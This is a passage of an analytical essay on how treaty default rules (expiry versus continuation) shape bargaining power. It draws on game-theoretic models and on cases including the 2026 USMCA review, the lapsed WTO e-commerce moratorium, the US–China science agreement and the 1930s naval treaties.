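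The 150 participants were students at the University of California, Irvine, in 15 sessions of ten. Accepted proposals put an average of 47 points into the public account when it reset and 57 when it carried over. In a third group, where the account carried over and the high-value player's θ was 55, the average was 65 points, although the efficient level had risen to 80. No group with a resetting account had the same θ, so the first two groups provide the cleanest test of the default.

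Players also accepted fewer proposals when the public account carried over (77 percent) than when rejection left them with nothing (89 percent). Carrying the account over raised total earnings only slightly, from 96.0 to 97.8 percent of the maximum, partly because proposers under the resetting rule were more generous than the theory predicts.

### Combining permanent and temporary terms

Dziuda and Loeper favor a fixed default because preferences change, while in the 2014 model a lasting default works better because power changes hands. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) study a setting with both problems. Two parties set spending on a public good in each of two periods. They value the good differently, those values can change, and the proposer is chosen at random.

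If all spending expires, the amount in the second period depends on who is in power, a risk both parties want to avoid. If all spending continues, either that risk remains or the first period's amount carries over even though conditions have changed. The parties may also choose a poor amount in the first period to protect their position in the second. Usually, neither rule alone is efficient over the two periods.

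Parties can combine a permanent program with a temporary change so that next year's default is already the right amount. Suppose the right amount is 80 this year and 50 next year. The parties can enact a permanent program of 50 and add 30 for one year. Next year the default is already 50, and neither party can find a change the other would accept. If the right amount is rising instead, they can set a higher permanent level and make a temporary cut. A treaty could do the same by setting a permanent limit along with a stricter one that expires.

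With more than two periods, one permanent amount and one temporary adjustment are no longer enough, because the parties need to set a suitable default for each later period. They can do this with sunset provisions that expire on different dates. Ali and colleagues likewise note that legislatures can bargain over a whole schedule of future policies, including phase-ins and sunsets, and so treat each period as a separate decision.

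A schedule works only if the parties can predict what they will need. For changes they cannot predict, Bowen and colleagues propose a rule that ties the terms to current conditions. Canada, for example, varies the maximum length of unemployment benefits with the local unemployment rate, and ancient Egypt varied its taxes with the flooding of the Nile. In the fishery, a formula linking the catch limit to the measured fish stock would remove A's reason to refuse a low limit this year, provided both countries trusted the measurement.

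### What happens when only one party has a veto?

In the two-player models, either player can block a change. Veto power is less equal in a body like the UN Security Council, where only the five permanent members have it. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies a committee of three that repeatedly divides a fixed sum. A proposal needs the votes of the one veto holder and at least one other member. If it fails, the last division stays in place.

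In the equilibrium Nunnari describes, the veto holder eventually gets almost everything. It can block any cut to its share, and it can win increases by playing the other two parties against each other. Its share grows gradually because a patient partner wants extra compensation for accepting a weaker position in later rounds.

Nunnari ran the game with 96 students at the University of California, San Diego, who divided 60 units per round. The chance of another round was one half in some sessions and three quarters in others. The veto holder's average share rose over the rounds, but more slowly in the sessions with longer games. In those sessions, a veto holder whose proposal passed took an average of 17 units from the richer of the other two members, gave 9 to the poorer one and kept 8. Once the veto holder had at least two-thirds of the total, its share stayed at or above that level about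 98 percent of the time.

The theory was less accurate about equal divisions. It predicts that they collapse at once, but roughly equal splits survived from one round to the next 80 percent of the time in the longer games and 55 percent in the shorter ones. Communication might make such splits last even longer. *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, by Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, reports another experiment with a moving default, in which coalitions formed more often and lasted longer when members could communicate. Public messages led to more coalitions that included everyone, while private messages led to more that left someone out.

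Nunnari also finds that the veto holder cannot increase its share if only the other members can make proposals. For treaties, the danger is greatest where only a few states have a veto. If every party must consent to new terms, no majority can take from one member to reward another.

### How well do these models fit treaties?

Dziuda and Loeper name international treaties, including those of the World Trade Organization, as one application of their work. Treaties fit well in one respect, since the parties usually need one another's consent to change the terms. But a state can often leave a treaty, whereas a legislative minority cannot exempt itself from a law.

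The right to leave changes the fishery example. Suppose that A can withdraw next year, at a loss of 1, and then fish as it likes. After a recovery it would lose 1 by leaving rather than 4 by staying, so accepting the low limit now means an average loss of only 0.5. That is less than its gain of 1, so A accepts. If A would lose 3 by leaving, the average loss is 1.5 and A refuses. Large losses from withdrawal can keep an existing treaty in force, as the earlier examples showed, but they also make states more cautious about what they agree to.

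The 2014 result on public goods is harder to apply to treaties because it relies on parties taking turns as proposer, and in most treaty talks any government can make an offer. Budget programs also pay out automatically, while a treaty limit works only if states comply. Still, governments change, and one that expects to lose office may want terms its successor will find hard to undo. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model talks in which one government may lose an election before the two sides renegotiate, and cite the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as examples of the problem.

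Dziuda and Loeper assume that players respond only to current conditions and the current default, which they justify partly by the short careers of legislators. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades could instead reward past cooperation. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) describes a limit to this. Suppose a state gets b in each round if it accepts a proposal and a larger payoff, s, if it vetoes. With a discount factor of δ, accepting forever is worth b/(1 − δ) and vetoing forever is worth s/(1 − δ). The veto is better however patient the state is, so repeating the same offer cannot win its lasting consent. The other side has to improve the offer or give something in return on another issue.

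### Finite terms as planned renegotiation

States often handle an uncertain future by agreeing for a limited time. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos notes in *(Re)discovering the continent* that the popularity of finite terms seems to contradict the common view in international relations that states make their promises credible by making it hard for themselves to back out. Her explanation is that a state may turn down a useful agreement if it fears being stuck with it after conditions change.

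In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) treats a finite term as insurance. She predicts that states will use one more often when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less often when it is burdensome to use. Her hypotheses held up well in statistical tests.

For example, the 1962 International Coffee Agreement divided export quotas among producing countries for a limited period, and the members changed the division in 1968, 1976 and 1983. A country that expected to grow more coffee could accept a small quota in 1962 because it would get another chance to bargain. The countries cooperated for decades under a series of short agreements.

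Finite terms that renew automatically may not lead to any renegotiation. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the choice of term depends on the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate, as well as on uncertainty.

### How an expiry date affects investment

A coming renegotiation can discourage investments that would make the treaty work better. Suppose a country can spend 3 on technology that will cut its cost of complying with a treaty by 4. If the terms are fixed for long enough, it keeps the whole saving and gains 1. If the treaty lapses before the saving arrives, the saving adds 4 to the value of renewal, and two equally skilled bargainers split that gain equally. The country would get back only 2 of the 3 it spent, so it does not invest.

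In *Climate Contracts* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad models climate treaties in which countries can agree on emissions but not on how much to invest in clean technology. They invest too little when a treaty is short or close to expiring, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply will face demands to cut more in the next agreement. Harstad's solution is to set stricter limits in short treaties and tighten them toward the end of the term, so that countries need the technology to comply.

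An expiry date can also encourage investments that are useful only if the treaty ends. Suppose a state can spend 1 on a factory for weapons that the treaty bans, and the factory would be worth 3 to it without the treaty. Under a lapse rule, building the factory raises the state's disagreement payoff by 3 and its share of a renewed agreement by 1.5. The state therefore gains 0.5 even if the treaty is renewed and the factory never opens. If both states do this, the effects on their bargaining positions cancel out and each has wasted 1. Renewal is also less valuable than before, because both are now better prepared to do without it.

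Under a continuation rule, preparing for life without the treaty gives a state leverage only if it makes a threat to leave credible. States therefore have more reason to prepare under a lapse rule, especially in the treaty's last years.

### When one side is gaining strength

The timing of the next bargain matters most when the parties expect their relative power to change. Suppose a treaty between A and B is worth 10 a year in total. Without it, A would get 1 a year and B would get 5. An even split of the surplus gives A 3 and B 7. Both expect A to be stronger in five years, so that without a treaty A would get 5 and B would get 1. A bargain struck then would give A 7 and B 3.

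A therefore wants any long-term bargain to come after it has grown stronger. In the meantime it would prefer a short treaty, or would rather wait than accept permanent terms based on its current weakness. B wants to lock in today's terms, and if the treaty has an expiry date, B will want to extend it early. What each gets after the five years depends on the default:

| Rule after the first five years | A gets per year | B gets per year |
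|---|---|---|
| Lapse rule, with a new bargain | 7 | 3 |
| Continuation rule, free exit | 5 | 5 |
| Continuation rule, exit costs A at least 2 a year | 3 | 7 |

If A can leave freely, B only has to match the 5 that A could get by leaving. B keeps its full 7 only if exit costs are high enough to hold A to the original terms. A then loses 2 a year, the kind of opportunity cost Meyer describes in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*.

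*Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) explain how a shift in power can prevent agreement. A rising state can promise not to exploit its strength later, but once it is strong it will have an incentive to demand new terms. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, even though both sides would be better off with a lasting settlement. The rising state can try to prevent this by making large concessions now, but if power is shifting quickly enough, even giving the declining state everything available today will not make up for what it expects to lose later.

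Treaty clauses can ease this problem only as far as they bind the rising state. Under a lapse rule, the declining state knows when it will have to bargain again from a weaker position. A continuation rule removes that date, but it protects the declining state only if the rising one would lose a lot by leaving the treaty or breaking its terms. The parties may also disagree about who is rising. If each expects to be stronger relative to the other in five years, both will want a short treaty, and at least one will be wrong and regret that choice.

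## What have states gained by refusing to renew an expiring agreement?

In theory, a state that loses little when an agreement ends can ask for something in return for renewing it. Governments have recently tested this with a trade agreement, a ban on digital tariffs and a science agreement. The United States withheld renewal of the trade and science agreements. It wanted a long extension of the ban on digital tariffs, which other countries resisted.

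### How the USMCA review works

Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative in the first Trump administration, did not want the USMCA to become another "eternal" agreement like NAFTA, according to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026). His government proposed a five-year term, but Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that it would keep unsettling investment decisions. The result was Article 34.7, a compromise that the Baker Institute's *A New Chapter in Trade* describes as "complex and convoluted."

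The agreement's 16-year term runs until July 2036. According to the text published by the International Trade Administration (2023), a US agency, a commission of the three trade ministers conducts the joint review in the sixth year, and each country can send it recommendations at least a month beforehand. If all three heads of government confirm that they want a new term, the agreement extends automatically and the next review follows within six years. If any of them does not, the yearly reviews begin, but the three leaders can still extend the agreement at any time without renegotiating it.

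US law also requires the US trade representative to report to Congress at least 180 days before the six-year review. The report must state whether the United States favors an extension. The deadline for each yearly review is 70 days beforehand.

On July 1, 2026, Canada and Mexico confirmed that they wanted to extend the USMCA. The United States answered that it "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form," according to White & Case.

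### Why a distant expiry is a weak threat

Canada and Mexico needed the renewal more than the United States did. In 2025, the United States supplied nearly 59 percent of Canada's goods imports and 38 percent of Mexico's, according to *What 'Not Renewed' Means* (Blanco, 2026). Each country bought only about 15 percent of American exports. Canada and Mexico also send most of their exports to the United States. The United States depends on this trade to some extent too, since American materials and parts make up about 30 percent of the value of the manufactured goods it imports from Mexico.

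The American refusal to extend the agreement did not change trade in 2026. Suppose that losing the agreement today would mean a loss of 100 for Canada, counting all future years, and that Canada discounts future losses by 5 percent a year. Losing it in 2036 would then mean a loss of about 61 in today's terms. If Canada also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a later American president will extend the agreement before then, the expected loss falls to about 31.

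Canada therefore has reason to wait for a friendlier government. President Trump leaves office in January 2029, more than seven years before the agreement would end. Change could come sooner in Congress. According to Percival (2026), in *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, the Democrats take control there in January 2027 and have signaled that they will prioritize ending the trade war with Canada.

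The United States already had a faster way out, because any party can leave on six months' notice. By the same calculation, Canada would lose about 98 from a notice of withdrawal today, three times its loss from the refusal to extend. But by withdrawing, the United States would lose its own benefits just as quickly, so the threat works only if Canada believes the United States would follow through. The United States loses much less in the short run by refusing an extension, and it has done so. Article 34.7 thus gave it a threat that is weaker than withdrawal but more credible.

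The expiry date can still discourage some investment long before 2036. A car plant that opens in 2028 and runs for 20 years would operate for 12 of them after the agreement had ended. Its owner could avoid much of that risk by building in the United States, the largest of the three markets. The uncertainty therefore probably reduces investment in Canada and Mexico more than in the United States, although American carmakers would suffer too. Blanco describes a typical arrangement in which a company makes a car's frame in northern Mexico and assembles the car in central Mexico with an American engine.

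### What has the United States obtained so far?

The United States has negotiated with each neighbor separately, although an extension requires all three countries to agree. The first two rounds with Mexico, in May and June, came before the refusal and covered steel and aluminum, agriculture, labor, and rules on how much of a car must come from North America. A third round opened on July 21 without Canada, which faced new American tariffs at the time, according to KSL's *US, Mexico resume USMCA trade talks*. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that week he wanted provisional agreements by the end of the year, according to Forbes México's *Jefe de Comercio de EU busca alcanzar acuerdos provisionales sobre el T-MEC* (2026).

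Mexico has come closest to a deal. After meeting Trump on November 18, President Claudia Sheinbaum said the negotiators were "very far along," and she expected to see him again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Even a complete deal with Mexico would not extend the USMCA unless the United States was also willing to extend it with Canada. The deal might also need approval from Congress, and Blanco points out that the law that expedited votes on trade agreements expired in 2021. Mexico therefore cannot be sure what it would get in return for its concessions.

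Canada walked out of formal talks in August. According to Percival, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Washington wanted to restrict the trade deals Canada could strike elsewhere, would not give up high tariffs on some vehicles, and was putting Canadian safeguards for culture and language at risk. Greer disputed parts of this account, including the claim that French-language rules had been a major obstacle. The United States then put tariffs on billions of dollars of Canadian goods, and Canada retaliated. By early November, the United States was taxing about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 percent, according to Mendoza's *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (2026).

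The pressure has lowered Canada's expectations. Its chief negotiator with the United States, Janice Charette, told a parliamentary committee on November 17 that Canada should prepare for a world without fully tariff-free trade. Her aim was the lowest possible tariffs on the fewest products. If Canada signs on those terms, the United States will have won a large change to the original bargain. The pressure has also pushed Canada toward other partners. In the week of Charette's testimony, Carney and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to ease restrictions on Canadian pork and seafood and on some Chinese steel and aluminum.

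It is hard to credit any of this to Article 34.7. The tariffs hurt Canada immediately, and the United States could have imposed them without a review. Brookings found that the review became mixed up with migration, fentanyl, border security and the "Section 232" tariffs, which American presidents impose on national security grounds. None of these issues required a review. Trump had earlier got the USMCA itself by threatening to leave NAFTA, which had a six-month withdrawal clause and no expiry date.

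The review brought modest advantages that recur every year. It gave the talks a date, made Canada and Mexico state in writing that they wanted to continue, and let the United States express dissatisfaction without starting a withdrawal that might have alarmed markets and Congress.

### The WTO's ban on digital tariffs

In the second case, the countries that refused had much less economic power. In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. This promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, had to be renewed by consensus, usually at a ministerial conference held about every two years, so any one of the 166 members could block renewal. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that the moratorium was also only a political commitment, which members could not enforce through the WTO's dispute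 system.

At first, members renewed the moratorium routinely. It lapsed after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 only because those meetings failed over other issues, and members restored it in 2001 and 2004. As more trade moved online, some developing countries came to think the moratorium cost them tariff revenue and took away a way to protect young digital companies. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal in 2022 and relented only in the last days of the conference.

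Members also made the lapse rule stricter. Their 2022 decision set an end date but mentioned a possible extension. The 2024 decision ended the moratorium at the next conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention an extension. Manak, a trade expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote at the time that the deal had pushed "the same standoff two years down the road."

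The conference opened in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 with the members far apart, and they spent it bargaining over the length of the next term.

| Stage | Who | Length |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | United States | Permanent |
| Before the conference | Brazil; separately, the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group | Until the next conference |
| Draft at the conference | The official who led the talks | Options from four to six years |
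| Last American position | United States and its partners | To the end of 2030, with a review after four years |
| Last position of the holdouts | Brazil and Turkey | Two years |
| May 2026, after the lapse | Turkey | Will not block a temporary extension on the terms in the conference chair's summary |

The United States had moved a long way from seeking a permanent ban. India and South Africa had also moved, by no longer insisting that the moratorium expire. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) claims that 164 members agreed to an extension until the end of 2030 and that only Brazil and Turkey blocked it. But the United States also turned down a two-year extension that Brazil and Turkey would have accepted. The conference ended on March 30 without a decision, and the moratorium expired.

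Each side blamed the other for the deadlock. BasisPoint Insight's *WTO’s MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines* argues that the American demand for a permanent ban caused it, but the United States had dropped that demand by the end. A fairer reading is that each side preferred no moratorium to the other's last offer, or at least acted as if it did.

### How a second moratorium became part of the bargain

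The talks also covered a promise that mattered more to developing countries, concerning TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. For most trade in goods and services, a WTO member can bring a "non-violation complaint" that another member's policy takes away a benefit it had expected, even if the policy breaks no rule. For example, if a government legally let another manufacturer make a patented medicine, the patent owner's country could complain that it had lost expected sales.

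TRIPS ruled out non-violation complaints for its first five years, from 1995 to 1999, and WTO members repeatedly extended the exemption, according to Third World Network. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that early in the Yaoundé conference, some developing countries wanted a longer exemption in return for accepting a longer e-commerce moratorium, which bans digital tariffs.

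Linking the two extensions should in principle have made a deal easier, because each group of countries wanted one and could grant the other in exchange. But the link also meant that a dispute over one term could end both agreements. Because Brazil and Turkey refused, other developing countries lost a protection they had expected to keep. A plan for reforming the WTO, whose adoption depended on an e-commerce deal, also went back to Geneva unresolved, as did a decision that would have let the poorest countries keep their special trade treatment for longer as they grew richer.

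### How much did the substitutes replace?

The United States could also obtain commitments outside the WTO. Jose cites an analysis of its recent tariff deals with nine trading partners, several of which promised never to charge duties on electronic transmissions. They did so under the threat of higher American tariffs on other goods and received no equivalent concessions.

After the lapse, the United States and 22 other WTO members declared that they would not charge each other such duties from May 8, 2026. A revised declaration on September 1 had 25 sponsors, counting the European Union as one, according to *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), a report critical of the American initiative. The sponsors included Japan, South Korea, Mexico and Britain, but not Brazil, India, China or Canada. The declaration has no end date and covers both the content of a transmission and the signal that carries it, which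 settles among its sponsors a question WTO members had argued over for years.

A separate group of 67 members, which does not include the United States, has adopted interim arrangements for an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that would permanently ban the duties among its parties. The group wanted to make the agreement part of the WTO's rules, but that also requires consensus. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that in July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned the agreement's legal status.

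These substitutes reduced what the United States lost from the lapse and may explain why it would not accept a two-year extension. It already had promises from nearly all its major trading partners, according to USTR. It lost the commitment of the countries that had not signed anything, some of which are large markets for American technology companies. *World Trade Organization Ministerial Post-Mortem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that some governments already had the means to collect the duties and could start soon. Jose expects most governments to move slowly, because customs officials would have to decide where a download comes from, what it is worth and when it crosses the border.

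### Has Geneva restored either moratorium?

Neither moratorium was back in force after the WTO's General Council, its main body between conferences, met on October 5–6. The council made no concrete decisions, and the e-commerce moratorium remained lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. In May, China had called for a joint deal on both moratoria, in a statement quoted by Third World Network. By September, Brazil was the only member openly holding out over the length of an extension, but one member can block a decision because the WTO requires consensus.

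Members may still eventually reach a deal, since they took nearly two years to restore the moratorium after Seattle. Unlike then, some members now object to the terms themselves.

By refusing, Brazil kept its freedom to charge digital duties, which two more years of the moratorium would have postponed, and avoided a promise lasting until the end of 2030. It has gained very little else. Brazil gave a lack of progress on agriculture as its reason for holding out, but Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress on farm trade or any other major issue in the weeks before the October meeting. The refusal has so far failed to win concessions on agriculture, though it was a success for a government that valued the freedom to charge duties above all.

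### The US–China science agreement

The United States did better with its Science and Technology Agreement with China. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, shortly after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It provides a framework for joint research by government agencies but does not require either side to fund it. In one project, American and Chinese health researchers showed that folic acid taken around the start of pregnancy helps prevent serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

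The governments usually renewed the agreement for about five years at a time. Before it was due to expire in August 2023, ten Republican members of the House of Representatives urged the Biden administration to let it lapse, arguing that China would use the research for its military. Many American scientists wanted to keep it, and two Stanford physicists organized a letter defending it. China publicly favored renewal and said it was waiting for the United States to finish an internal review.

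The Biden administration agreed to extend the agreement for six months in August 2023 and for another six in February 2024, rather than renew it for five years, while it sought new terms. The agreement lapsed on August 27, 2024, without a third extension. On December 13, the two governments signed a new version that ran for five years from the date of the lapse.

The new text was closer to what the United States had wanted. According to the State Department, it covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. It has stronger provisions on researcher safety and on sharing data equally. These provisions may not lead to more data sharing in practice, since China has separate laws that restrict sending data abroad.

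Securing the gain took nearly 16 months of negotiation after the original deadline, including three and a half months with no agreement in force. During that time, agencies and researchers could not know whether a new joint project would have a legal framework. This harm was small compared with that of a trade war, which helps explain why the United States could wait.

The coming change of US administration may have put more pressure on the two governments than the treaty's own deadlines did. They let the August 2024 deadline pass and then settled five weeks before Trump returned to office. His administration might have refused any renewal, so both China and the outgoing American officials had reason to finish before January.

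### Short renewals as a bargaining tactic

The six-month extensions kept the science agreement in force while leaving the United States free to refuse a longer one. A government that offers a short renewal avoids blame for an immediate lapse and can ask again for better terms when the extension runs out. The other side has to decide whether a few more months are worth the uncertainty. Short renewals therefore favor whichever state can more easily do without firm plans.

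But a short renewal also makes delay easier. If research or trade continues as before, neither side has much reason to concede until the next deadline. The WTO used two-year renewals for decades and never settled what the moratorium covered.

A state that sells its consent to renewal earns more from short extensions if the price is going to rise and the buyers will not pay for the increase in advance. Suppose the other members would give Brazil 1 for each year of the moratorium. Brazil would earn 5 from either one five-year extension or five one-year extensions. But if the price starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year, five yearly sales bring in 15, while a five-year sale at the first year's price brings in only 5.

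Both conditions plausibly hold for the digital moratorium. The promise has become more valuable as online trade has grown since 1998, so a country that expects this to continue would rather wait to trade its consent for concessions. Those concessions are also hard to spread over time. Brazil wanted movement on agriculture, and it could hardly ask for two and a half times as much reform in return for a five-year extension instead of a two-year one. A promise of future farm reform might also be worthless once Brazil had given up its veto until 2030.

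Jose notes that regular renewal had made the moratorium a recurring source of leverage in wider negotiations. The dispute over whether to extend it for two years or nearly five was therefore partly about how often members could use that leverage. The United States strongly disliked the two-year offer because it would have had to start making concessions for the next renewal almost at once.

The yearly reviews of the USMCA follow a similar schedule, but the agreement continues until 2036 even if the three governments achieve nothing at a review. The United States can raise its demands every year, but Canada does not need annual U.S. consent to keep the existing terms.

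### Does the state that loses least get its way?

The bargaining model predicts that the state with the least to lose from a lapse will get the better terms. The three cases only partly support this.

| | USMCA | WTO e-commerce moratorium | US–China science agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The United States refused a new 16-year term | Brazil and Turkey refused more than two years; the United States refused only two | The United States refused a full renewal on the old terms |
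| Who needed renewal more | Canada and Mexico | The United States | Probably China |
| What the holdout wanted | New rules for cars, metals and other goods, and limits on Canada's policies | A shorter term and, according to Brazil, progress on agriculture | Narrower scope, safer conditions for researchers and more equal data sharing |
| What it had obtained | Advanced talks with Mexico but no new agreement by November 18, 2026 | Freedom from a long commitment, but no progress on agriculture by October 2026 | Most of this, at least in the text |
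| What the lapse or its prospect cost | Uncertainty for investors in all three countries | Both moratoria, and delays to WTO reform | Nearly 16 months of uncertainty, partly with no agreement in force |

The US-China science agreement best fits the idea that the state with less need for renewal gains more. China said publicly that it wanted renewal, the Biden administration could wait, and the final text moved toward the American position. But public statements are poor evidence of what a government needs, because a state that hopes for concessions has reason to look reluctant. Congress also supported the American doubts, and the administration would have been attacked at home if it had agreed to the old terms. Muthoo describes this kind of domestic constraint, which could have strengthened the American bargaining position even if both countries valued the research equally.

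The WTO case fits the model's prediction about who had power but not its prediction about the outcome. Brazil had less to lose from a lapse than the United States because it buys more digital products than it sells. Under the model, the United States should then have accepted a short extension or offered something in return for a longer one, since either deal would have left both sides better off than the lapse, but neither happened.

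One explanation is that the United States and Brazil misjudged each other. The moratorium's opponents had given way at the last moment in 2022, and members had reached another late compromise in 2024. American negotiators could reasonably have expected the same again, while Brazil may have expected the United States to accept a two-year extension rather than none. The conference was also badly organized for a late decision. *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (Trade β Blog, 2026) reports that Cameroon, the host, later complained that most ministers go home after two days, before members begin to make decisions. The officials who remain may lack the authority to change their government's position overnight.

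Brazil may also have refused for political reasons outside the WTO. Trump had singled it out for criticism and high tariffs, and CSIS speculates, by its own account, that Brazil took the chance to retaliate. If so, the lapse gave Brazil some satisfaction that a calculation of trade and tariff revenue would leave out. Turkey was ready to accept a temporary extension within two months of the lapse, which suggests that not every refusal reflected a firm interest. Either Turkey had never cared much about the length of the extension, or it had decided that holding out was no longer worthwhile.

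The lapse rule made the difference for the e-commerce moratorium. If the moratorium had continued until members agreed by consensus to end it, Brazil and Turkey could not have ended it for everyone, and it would still be in force. In the science talks, the rule let the Biden administration put the agreement at risk by doing nothing, whereas under a continuation rule it would have had to threaten to leave. The rule has mattered least in North America, because the United States can also withdraw or impose tariffs that take effect within weeks.

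A lapse rule therefore gives the most additional power to states with few other ways to pressure their partners. It can even be a handicap for a strong state, as the United States found in Yaoundé. The United States could use tariffs to win promises on digital trade from one country after another, but not to get a consensus among 166 members.

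## What happens when an agreement continues unless someone ends it?

In the trade and science talks, the United States put an agreement at risk by withholding its consent. Under a continuation rule, a government that dislikes the terms has to act to end the agreement. Japan faced both rules at once in the 1930s, in two naval treaties with the same powers.

### Two naval treaties with different defaults

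The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's limit was 60 percent of the American one for both capital ships and aircraft carriers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

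The London treaty would expire at the end of 1936, but the Washington treaty would continue unless one of the powers gave two years' notice. Japan wanted equality with the two larger navies. If it simply waited, the limits on its cruisers would expire, but those on its battleships and carriers would remain.

The London treaty also required the powers to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement. Nothing in the treaty was to prejudice their positions at that conference, according to the text in the National Library of New Zealand. This clause was meant to keep temporary terms from becoming the baseline for the next bargain. The Washington treaty was a greater obstacle for Japan. If Japan had not given notice to end it, Britain and the United States could have rejected every Japanese proposal and kept the 60 percent ratio for battleships. Japan gave notice before the conference, which changed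 the reversion point from the old ratio to no limit.

According to the UK Parliament's treaty record, Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the last day it could do so and be free of the treaty by the end of 1936. After that, each month of delay would have extended the limits by only a month, rather than committing Japan to another long term. Notice in June 1935, for example, would have ended the treaty in June 1937.

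### What the notice cost Japan

Japan first tried to share the responsibility by asking the other powers to give notice jointly. They all refused, so Japan had to "act singly," according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. One power's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so a joint notice would have had the same legal effect, but it would have made the end of the treaty look like a common decision. Under a lapse rule, Japan would not have needed to ask, because the treaty would have expired without anyone giving notice.

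The diplomatic reaction was mild. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull expressed "genuine regret" but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. He pointed out that the limits would apply for two more years, which left time to negotiate. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation at the naval talks in London, had advised Washington to wait a few days before commenting, because an immediate statement would seem provocative. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* (1934), he argued against punishing Japan for something it had "a legal right to do." He contrasted the notice with Japan's violation of a separate treaty on China. The exit clause thus made leaving easier, because the other powers could not complain of a breach.

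The Japanese navy welcomed the notice. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reports "great rejoicings" at the decision, which senior naval officials radioed to their squadrons and bases. Accepting the limits had been more dangerous. In November 1930, a gunman shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, whose government had agreed to the London treaty over the naval staff's objections.

Japan took a larger risk with its security. The ratio had also restrained the United States, which could build far more ships than Japan. The Washington treaty also barred new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American Philippines and Guam, British Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups. That ban kept Western bases near Japan weak. Japan could not end the ratio and keep the ban, because its notice ended the whole treaty. The United States was slow to use its new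 freedom, and in 1939 the House of Representatives refused to pay for harbor works on Guam.

### What followed the notice

The powers met in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the next month when the others would not accept equality. Britain, the United States and France then signed their own treaty, which limited the size of individual ships and guns but set no ratios. It had a fixed term ending on December 31, 1942, according to the text in the National Library of New Zealand.

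Even this treaty's limit on battleship guns depended on Japan. The limit was 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 inches if any Washington treaty power had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, according to the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*, and the limit rose. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns and nearly twice the tonnage the Washington treaty had allowed for a single ship.

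The two older treaties ended on the same day, so the continuation rule did not keep the battleship limits in force any longer than a lapse rule would have. It did give the other powers two years' warning and make clear that Japan had ended the treaty, but the Times of London, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, wrote that everyone had foreseen the notice. Japan had already occupied Manchuria and announced its departure from the League of Nations, so being seen as the country that left probably mattered less to it than it would have to most governments.

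### When Britain's ministers disagreed about the default

A continuation rule works only if the parties know whether anyone has given notice. In 1921, for example, the British government was unsure whether its alliance with Japan was about to expire.

Britain and Japan had last renewed their alliance on July 13, 1911, for ten years. It would continue after that unless one of them gave notice a year before the term ended, and either could later end it on twelve months' notice. On July 8, 1920, five days before the deadline for notice, they sent a joint note to the League of Nations. In the note, which Hansard (1920) prints in full, they recognized that the alliance was not entirely consistent with the League's Covenant and would have to be made consistent if it continued after July 1921. Members of Parliament asked whether the alliance would now renew automatically, but the minister declined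 to add anything to the note. The alliance would end in a year if the note counted as notice, and would otherwise continue with no fixed end date.

The question was still open in June 1921, when the prime ministers of Britain and its dominions met in London with representatives of India. *Prelude to a New World Order* (Cassidy 1975) follows the debate through the minutes. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, told the meeting that the alliance would legally expire on July 13, and that the Cabinet had decided to extend it for three months. He favored renewal, as did Billy Hughes of Australia, who feared that an isolated and humiliated Japan would endanger his country. Arthur Meighen of Canada opposed any renewal because the United States disliked the alliance, and Canada would suffer most from a quarrel between Britain and the Americans.

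Prime Minister David Lloyd George then announced that the note had not been a notice of termination, and the Lord Chancellor, Britain's senior legal officer, upheld this view. Lloyd George said this seemed "completely to change the whole situation." The ministers no longer had to decide whether to renew the alliance, only whether to denounce it. Meighen agreed that this was quite a different question and dropped his demand for termination. The conference agreed unanimously to leave the alliance in force, let the Covenant prevail wherever the two conflicted, and seek a wider conference on the Pacific.

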